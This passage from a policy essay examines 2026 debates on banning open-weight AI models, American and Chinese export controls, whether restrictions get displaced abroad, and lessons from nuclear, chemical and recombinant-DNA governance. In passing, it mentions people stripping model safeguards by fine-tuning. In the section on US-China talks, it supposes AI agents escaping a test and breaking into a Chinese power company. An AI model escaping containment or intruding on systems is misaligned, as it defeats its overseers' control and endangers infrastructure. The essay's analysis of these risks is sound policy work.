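MacCarthy accepts that people can strip an open model's safeguards, but replies that they can also defeat a closed model's, for instance through fine-tuning. This is a good argument for testing both kinds. Closed models are still easier to control, because the host can detect the attempt and close the user's account.

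MacCarthy also compares a ban to laws against child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. A banned model would move to hidden parts of the internet, where ordinary users and companies would not go. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images, even though the images are widely illegal. Governments did not ban the original models, so this does not test his proposal, but it suggests that determined offenders would keep using a banned model once they had it.

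Opponents of broader bans stress what the public would lose. The Atlantic Council warns that barring Chinese open models could weaken competition, since American start-ups and scientists regularly use open models, and urges governments to "regulate conduct, not code". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models would favour closed models at home and let other countries lead in open ones. Anthropic, which would gain from weaker competition, also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

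Most of these objections are weaker against MacCarthy's version, because start-ups could keep using any model that passed the tests. It would still depend on the tests being able to identify a dangerous model, and on governments not failing models for commercial or political reasons.

A ban on hosting would work best against harms that grow with the number of offenders, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, because many offenders would not bother to find a forbidden model and run it themselves. It would do much less to stop a skilled group that had saved the weights before the ban or downloaded them from abroad, and one such group could be enough to carry out an attack with a pathogen.

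## Whether rival countries undo one country's restrictions

If one country bans a model, people elsewhere can still publish it. Critics of development rules apply this point to restrictions in general, arguing that if the United States holds back its own models, people will use Chinese ones and the world will be no safer. Brookings made part of this argument, warning that penalising open models at home would let other countries lead in them. Two decisions in 2026 partly test the argument. In June, the United States cut off foreigners' access to two American models, and in October, China proposed export controls on its own models.

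### The displacement argument

The argument is that if a government restricts a model or a kind of research, developers will move the work abroad, or users will switch to a foreign model that does the same job. The danger would stay as large as before, and the first country would lose income, expertise and knowledge of what developers are doing.

Moving abroad is hard for a frontier company because it would have to persuade its staff to move and to obtain tens of thousands of advanced chips in the new country. Most of those chips are American designs, so the US government could refuse to license their shipment. A small firm that fine-tunes other people's models needs much less hardware and could move far more easily.

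People can switch to a foreign model more easily than a laboratory can move abroad, but switching cancels out a restriction only if several conditions hold. The foreign model has to be about as good at the dangerous task, and the people the government wants to stop must be able to get it and run it. It also has to become available quickly, because even a few months' delay helps if defenders use the time well. Finally, the harm has to come from people using the model. A rule that prevents an accident inside an American laboratory still works even if people can download a Chinese model.

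Displacement can also be partial. Suppose a share *s* of harmful users switch to a substitute, and each then does *r* times as much harm as before. The harm that remains is *s* × *r* of the original. If 70% switch and each does 80% as much harm, 56% of the harm remains and the restriction has removed 44%. If 90% switch to a model with weaker safeguards and each does 1.2 times as much harm, the restriction has raised total harm to 108% of the original.

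This arithmetic suits fraud better than an attack with a pathogen, where it may be enough for one capable group to switch.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government began with a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework to let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to an October article in Lawfare.

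On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a much stricter directive to Anthropic. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that particular exports need a licence, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and access did not return until July 1.

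Some of the first customers to look elsewhere considered another American company. Fortune (2026) reported four days after the directive that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. When customers move from one American company to another, the American government still has influence over their supplier. It soon used that influence by asking OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

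China had no equal substitute in June. Fortune rated DeepSeek's V4 about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. That changed in mid-July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) says Moonshot claimed that K3's performance approached that of Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Using K3 through Moonshot's service cost a third as much as using Fable 5.

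If the directive had stayed in force, foreigners would have had a rough substitute for Fable after about five weeks. They could have downloaded the substitute after six, when Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

Hacking ability took much longer to replace. K3 was well behind the best closed models at breaking into networks, and the weights of K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5, came out nearly five months after the directive. General test scores can therefore overstate how quickly rivals replace the ability a government is trying to contain.

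The directive lasted less than three weeks, so nobody knows how many customers would have left for good. It may have affected trust for longer, because a foreign hospital or bank that builds on a closed American model now knows that a decision in Washington could cut off its access overnight.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted American officials to consider restricting foreign models as well as American ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes concern in Washington as Chinese open-weight models gained users overseas. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, officials reportedly considered sanctions and liability for American hosts. Nvidia and the other signatories of the industry letter opposed broad restrictions.

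By early December, the government had taken some narrow steps but had announced neither a general ban on Chinese open models nor an export blacklisting of Moonshot. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order dates from July 24 but that the government did not publish it until October 20. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and agencies can ask for exceptions.

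The displacement argument has little force against this order, which is meant to keep DeepSeek out of government systems and achieves that even if everyone else in the world keeps using the model. The hard part is finding out which suppliers' products contain a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek.

The June review appears to exclude open-weight models, which MacCarthy criticises. An American developer could therefore avoid government scrutiny without leaving the country by publishing its model's weights, the only form of release it cannot reverse. The incentive to do this is weak while the review is voluntary, but it would grow if Congress made the review compulsory without including open-weight models.

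### Why Chinese companies publish their models

The displacement argument usually assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. They have strong reasons to do so, including American policy. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the rise of Chinese open-weight models to late 2022, when the United States restricted chip exports to China in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese laboratories hurried to build their own models, and open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

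A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of customers while training its next model. If it publishes its current model's weights, other people supply the computing power to run it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives this as one reason for open release, along with the attention it attracts from investors and skilled staff. Chip controls may therefore have both slowed Chinese training and encouraged the releases that now worry US officials.

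Publishing is also a way to win customers. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that Chinese developers hope to sell cloud and support services to businesses that build on their models. BOFIT counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight ones in August. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. People outside Alibaba had made more than 100,000 variants of its Qwen models by March.

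The Chinese government could override these commercial motives. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, infers that Beijing did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped each release.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing models, but Webster notes that Xi next spoke about risk and the need for "security and controllability", and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Chinese regulations on generative AI give development and security equal weight, so in Webster's view the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

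Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to close its models. The government already checks internet users' identities and monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is a more likely reason. In August he said this threat had evidently not yet persuaded Beijing to close its models, partly because testers had found Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking. K3.1 Pro has since made that finding much less reassuring.

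Officials had begun to consider restrictions before Xi spoke. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that the Ministry of Commerce has led since June. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. But Chinese laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts could be true if the ministry was asking companies for advice but had not yet given them instructions.

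### Announcement No. 48

On October 16, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The proposal, published in the commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

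*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises details later given by a CCTV-linked social media account. A large model meets the catalogue's criteria if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranks in the world's top ten. The rules would also ban exports of models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

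Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third in July, so it would have met at least two of the three criteria before its release. Its weights are now public and fall outside the proposal. Alibaba could get its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 below the size limit by making it a sixth smaller, but the model might still rank in the top ten.

The ranking test moves with the frontier, so it avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. But it is better suited to protecting a technological lead than to preventing misuse, because a model could drop off the list once ten better models exist, even though it is just as good at hacking as before. The ministry also plans to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

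The proposal treats a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches people abroad. The table is based on the ministry spokesperson's explanation in the CCTV News interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
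| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On other computers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | An export, with an automatic licence |

The ministry says companies with automatic licences will be able to export almost as soon as they file. The Chinese proposal concentrates on transfers of the technology and leaves hosted access alone, whereas the American directive of June restricted foreigners' use of models whose weights never left Anthropic. Exempting hosted access is sensible for preventing misuse, since a host can still close a customer's account. But this reasoning makes the easy licence for published weights harder to justify, because publication gives up the most control.

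The proposal's hacking rules could matter more. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI technology for finding software flaws. The ministry cites attacks on critical infrastructure and the risk of such tools reaching "non-state actors". A frontier model's general coding ability lets it both write malicious code and find software flaws. If officials decided that such a model counted as malicious-code technology, its developer might not be able to apply for an export licence. A ban applied only to specialised tools would have little effect on open-weight models.

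One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and register exports they had started but not finished. Stan quotes the CCTV-linked account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" within a week.

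Under the official text, companies are asked only to provide information, but the account describes rights that they obtained by registering. If that wording is accurate, officials may already treat registration as permission, and may also feel able to refuse it. The two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the account.

The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Meanwhile, developers have kept releasing strong models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 became downloadable around the time of the announcement. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began.

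It is therefore no longer safe to assume that China will always publish its best models, though it is still publishing them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping releases but "is making clear that it can". It would be risky for an American law to depend on China either closing its models or keeping them open.

Chinese restrictions on publishing models would matter a great deal. Raschka's figures imply that if Chinese companies had published nothing, the lag would have been nearly four months longer, unless other developers had published similar models instead. In the earlier example of a hospital and its suppliers, that could be enough time for software makers to finish their fixes.

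The Chinese proposal would do less to reduce other risks, because it controls who receives a model but does not require anyone to test the model for safety first. A laboratory in Beijing could still have an accident with a model it never exported, and a government could use such a model against other countries.

### Access to large markets

A government can influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. The EU can fine a provider and withdraw its model from sale no matter where the company trained the model. A developer that expects to earn $200 million a year from European customers will normally accept $20 million in testing costs.

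Such conditions can affect what the developer offers customers in other countries. A company can easily use different filters in different countries, but it usually trains one model for all of them. If the EU required developers to remove certain biological data before training, users in Brazil would get the safer model too.

This influence is weaker when the developer gives the model away, as South Korea's dispute with DeepSeek showed. A laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe has little reason to care about a European fine. But the leading Chinese laboratories want to sell cloud services abroad, so the business model BOFIT describes gives foreign governments some influence over them.

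Conditions on market access work best when they cost companies little to meet. If the EU told the same developer to stop publishing weights altogether, the company might decide that worldwide adoption was worth more than $200 million a year and leave Europe.

Restrictions that name particular companies also invite retaliation. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on June 8. Two weeks later, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barred its public bodies from buying the products of 46 others, mostly in defence. CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a Japanese guide to the measures, describes both countries' actions.

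China had a similar reaction to the order against DeepSeek. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the commerce ministry is quoted accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese firms. China would find it harder to make that complaint about a safety test that American models also had to pass.

### When mutual restraint is stable

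The strongest reply to the displacement argument is that a rival may want to hold back out of self-interest. A simple model shows when this is enough to answer the argument.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to press ahead with a dangerous kind of development or hold back. If only one presses ahead, it gains an advantage worth 4 points and the other loses 6. If both press ahead, their advantages cancel out. Each country that presses ahead also exposes both countries to expected harm *h* from accidents and misuse. The table shows one country's result for three values of *h*.

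| Expected harm *h* | If the rival holds back | If the rival presses ahead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hold back: 0. Press ahead: 2 | Hold back: −8. Press ahead: −4 | Press ahead in either case |
| 5 | Hold back: 0. Press ahead: −1 | Hold back: −11. Press ahead: −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 8 | Hold back: 0. Press ahead: −4 | Hold back: −14. Press ahead: −16 | Hold back in either case |

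The displacement argument describes the first row. Both countries press ahead and each gets −4, although each would have gotten 0 if both had held back. A promise to stop would not last, because either country could gain by breaking it.

In the middle row, mutual restraint and a race are both stable once they begin. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and chips that can report on training runs would be most valuable in this case, because they could raise each country's confidence that the other will hold back without changing either country's interests.

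Governments can also change the payoffs. If other countries closed their markets to a country that pressed ahead, and this lowered its payoff by 3 points, its advantage from pressing ahead alone would fall from 4 to 1. Mutual restraint would then be stable even when *h* is only 2.

Nobody can measure these numbers for the United States and China, and the two governments may estimate them very differently. A government that expects AI to decide a future war might value the advantage at 40 instead of 4. Evidence of harm can also change a government's estimates. The break-in at Hugging Face gave American companies a reason to take *h* more seriously, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of models such as Mythos have worried Beijing too. The article says those abilities also led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions,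 so a frightening new model can raise both the perceived harm and the perceived advantage.

The values also differ between rules, since secure testing reduces a country's lead much less than a long pause does. If avoiding careless testing puts a country at a disadvantage of only half a point, the country should avoid it whenever *h* is above 0.5, whatever its rival does. Displacement is therefore a much better argument against long pauses than against laboratory safety rules.

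### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026. That month, their governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. The two countries have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of these steps limits what either country's companies can train or publish, but the incident channel could still prevent retaliation. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. The American government could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, and neither country would have to slow its research. This would work only if the American company promptly told its own government, which is another reason to require companies to report incidents.

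The dialogue has also continued despite some strain. When China's commerce ministry condemned the DeepSeek order in October, its statement also asked the United States to make good use of the dialogue. That is weak evidence of cooperation, since a ministry can praise talks that achieve nothing, but Beijing did not suspend the talks when it could have.

A binding limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each country would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would want to let foreign inspectors near its best AI systems. In the model, Amodei's plan to begin with limits among democracies works only if the expected harm is high enough, or the democracies' lead is large enough, for them to hold back before China does.

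### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries cannot train a frontier model and have to choose between American services and Chinese weights. Washington's June directive and Beijing's October proposal made both options less dependable. The Straits Times column warns that a Chinese cutoff would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

Published weights offer these countries some protection. A hospital in Malaysia that has saved a copy of Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. But the copy would fall behind newer models, and the hospital might get no fixes for flaws that researchers find later. Xinhua reports that countries across Southeast Asia are adopting Chinese models, and cites 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models worldwide. Xinhua is a state news agency and downloads are a poor measure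 of use, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations depend on these models.

A country with no frontier developer can do little about frontier training through its own laws. It can still regulate how its banks and hospitals use AI, join other countries in setting conditions for access to a larger market, and try to bring the two rivals into the same agreement.

China has built the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, for this purpose. It concentrates on helping developing countries build AI infrastructure and skills. The Asia Society notes that none of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy. China's commerce ministry has promised members easier access to controlled technology for joint projects, which gives countries a practical reason to join and gives members a reason not to criticise Chinese policy.

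Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both rivals, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

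The proposal's parts would face different obstacles. Governments could agree to disclose incidents without giving up any advantage in research, and a country that disclosed them would gain even if others were slow to follow. Independent checks would be more valuable, but they would require letting outsiders into secret laboratories. A promise to keep humans in control would be the easiest part to sign, but it would be the hardest to enforce unless the compact specified what a company or government had to do.

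Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. This order makes sense for limits on training, because Britain acting alone would have little effect on American or Chinese laboratories. But Britain has little reason to wait for the G20 before making rules on incident reporting and secure testing.

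## Lessons from nuclear, chemical and genetic technology

Rival governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, even during the Cold War. People who want to control AI at its source often cite the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, while those who want a pause cite the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. All three efforts achieved something, but the conditions they worked under only partly apply to AI.

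### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a State Department committee asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. The consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection, then agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

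Their main reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb require much the same equipment. A country could run a lawful plant for years and then convert it. Guarding against this at a single uranium plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

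*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was more hopeful about materials. Nobody could produce atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, and according to the report, further discoveries were unlikely to change that. Protection would have been vastly more difficult, it said, if clay or iron had worked instead. The report proposed that an international authority take over all the dangerous work and that countries lose the legal right to do it themselves. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would then not have to determine its purpose, because any such plant would be a violation.

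Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote in December, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy.

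Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. If Gromyko was right, better terms would not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

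Either explanation is discouraging for an American plan to limit AI training while American companies are ahead. China could suspect the same motive or want to catch up first.

### Counting kilograms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less than the Baruch Plan. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check their nuclear material. In exchange, they could share in civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

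The IAEA relies on the inspections that the consultants distrusted, but it has made them more manageable by concentrating on materials. To audit a plant, inspectors add its opening stock of material to what came in, then subtract what went out and what is left. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 380 and has 111 at the end, nine kilograms are missing.

Nine kilograms is serious because it exceeds a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a country with the necessary equipment would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

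| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a missing significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. Detection targets like this determine how often inspectors need to visit. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

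Accounting for nuclear material works less well at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty would be 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved the material. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

### Secret plants and the Khan network

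Inspectors can audit only the material they know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA has concluded that Iran also had an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency wrote an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries do not have to accept it.

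Designs have leaked more easily than materials. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch engineering firm, took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He and his suppliers later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and front companies in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

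Libya had bought a bomb design as well as centrifuge parts, but it was still years from having a weapon because it needed thousands of precisely made machines and people who could run them. The 1946 consultants' sponsors had similarly estimated that disclosing the information needed for negotiations might save a capable country at most one year of a five-year effort.

Inspectors also depend on governments to let them in. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared last year but has never let them inspect. By November inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months, while the agency's goal for detection is one month. The agency can warn about this, but only governments can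 put pressure on Iran.

### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned at a news conference that a president in the 1970s might have to deal with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

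Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiations, so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong. It also doesn't show how much the treaty achieved, because bombs are expensive and allies such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection. But *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) points out that dozens of countries have had the ability to build or acquire a bomb, and very few have done so. Controls on materials made attempts to build one slower and easier to notice, which gave other governments time to apply pressure.

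The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much less to disarm the countries that already had nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

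### Chemicals that are legal for some purposes

Chemical weapons are harder to control by restricting their ingredients, because many of those ingredients have ordinary uses. Cities disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty therefore has to cover chlorine's use as a weapon without banning the chemical itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, solves the problem of chemicals with both peaceful and military uses through its general purpose criterion. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, farming, medicine and research. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory testing gas masks could need a few grams of nerve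 agent, but not a tonne.

The Convention adds three lists, called schedules, so that inspectors don't have to examine the whole chemical industry equally closely.

| Chemical | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Plants above low thresholds must declare their activity and may face inspection |
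| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it |
| Not on any schedule | Chlorine | Use as a weapon is still illegal |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared plants and stockpiles. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because a false accusation would embarrass the accuser and a correct one could start a crisis.

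Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these declared stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, and OPCW inspectors verified the work. Nuclear arms control has achieved nothing comparable. Destroying the chemical stocks was easier to accept because most armies no longer thought they needed them, whereas the nuclear powers still rely on their nuclear weapons.

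The Chemical Weapons Convention has not prevented every attack. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Syria had evidently kept or remade some sarin, and inspectors had no reason to confiscate chlorine.

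In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Members did not add Novichok agents to the Convention's schedules until 2019, but using them as weapons was already illegal because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines controls on materials with a rule on use. Inspectors use its schedules of chemicals to decide where to look, and the rule on use still applies when the schedules are out of date. An AI law could combine a compute threshold with a general ban on developing any model for a mass-casualty attack, so that a model developed for that purpose would be illegal even if it fell below the threshold.

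Quantity is much harder to use as a test of purpose for AI models than for chemicals. An inspector who finds a tonne of sarin knows that it isn't for research, but one copy of a model's weights can do as much as a thousand, and a hospital and a terrorist would hold the same file. When a company hosts the model, its logs can give some evidence of a user's purpose, but if people run it on their own hardware, an inspector might find no evidence until someone has prepared an attack.

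Both approaches are weak against small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients through front companies, made sarin in its own plant and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and even if it had been, it would have applied to the cult only through Japanese law and police. The cult had money and trained chemists, yet it struggled to make pure sarin and to spread it effectively. Those difficulties probably saved many lives.

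### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from tumour viruses.

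Nobody checked whether scientists complied with the pause. According to Vermeer, Berg later wrote that all university and industrial laboratories had done so. Berg had a personal stake in the pause's success, but complying was fairly easy because few laboratories could yet do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They included American and European biologists, five Soviet scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials. The participants agreed that research should resume with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment.

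The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for genetic engineering research in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and required researchers to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. They banned the most worrying experiments. University committees reviewed the work, and the NIH could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules.

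The guidelines were binding only for research at institutions that took federal money. Companies could ignore them, though many chose to follow them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to cover everyone but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for all laboratories there.

Some genetic research moved to places where the rules were easier to meet. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene travelled to Britain to use a high-containment laboratory. Genentech made human insulin that year using chemically synthesized genes, which faced looser restrictions. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental treatment with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The NIH punished him by withdrawing some of his funding.

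Experiments suggested that recombinant DNA research was less dangerous than scientists had feared. The usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus were much less dangerous to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines for the research in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

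The technique has caused no known epidemic. The guidelines may have had little to do with this, since later evidence suggests most of the early experiments were fairly safe. Their clearer success was that research continued under public scrutiny while scientists collected that evidence, and that the rules were loosened once they had it.

The same approach would not have restrained a government that wanted weapons. While Soviet scientists were joining the consensus at Asilomar, their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors.

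The consensus has not lasted either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations, and he later went to prison. Vermeer, who treats the case as a failure of governance, reports that other researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. By 2018 the field was much larger, the tools were cheaper, and scientists no longer agreed on whether a moratorium was useful.

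### Conditions that helped

The cases differ most in what a regulator could find and count. The last two columns separate training a frontier model from copying one that someone else has trained.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Training a frontier model | Copying published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some ingredients, but many are common | Skills and a few enzymes, soon widely available | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | None |
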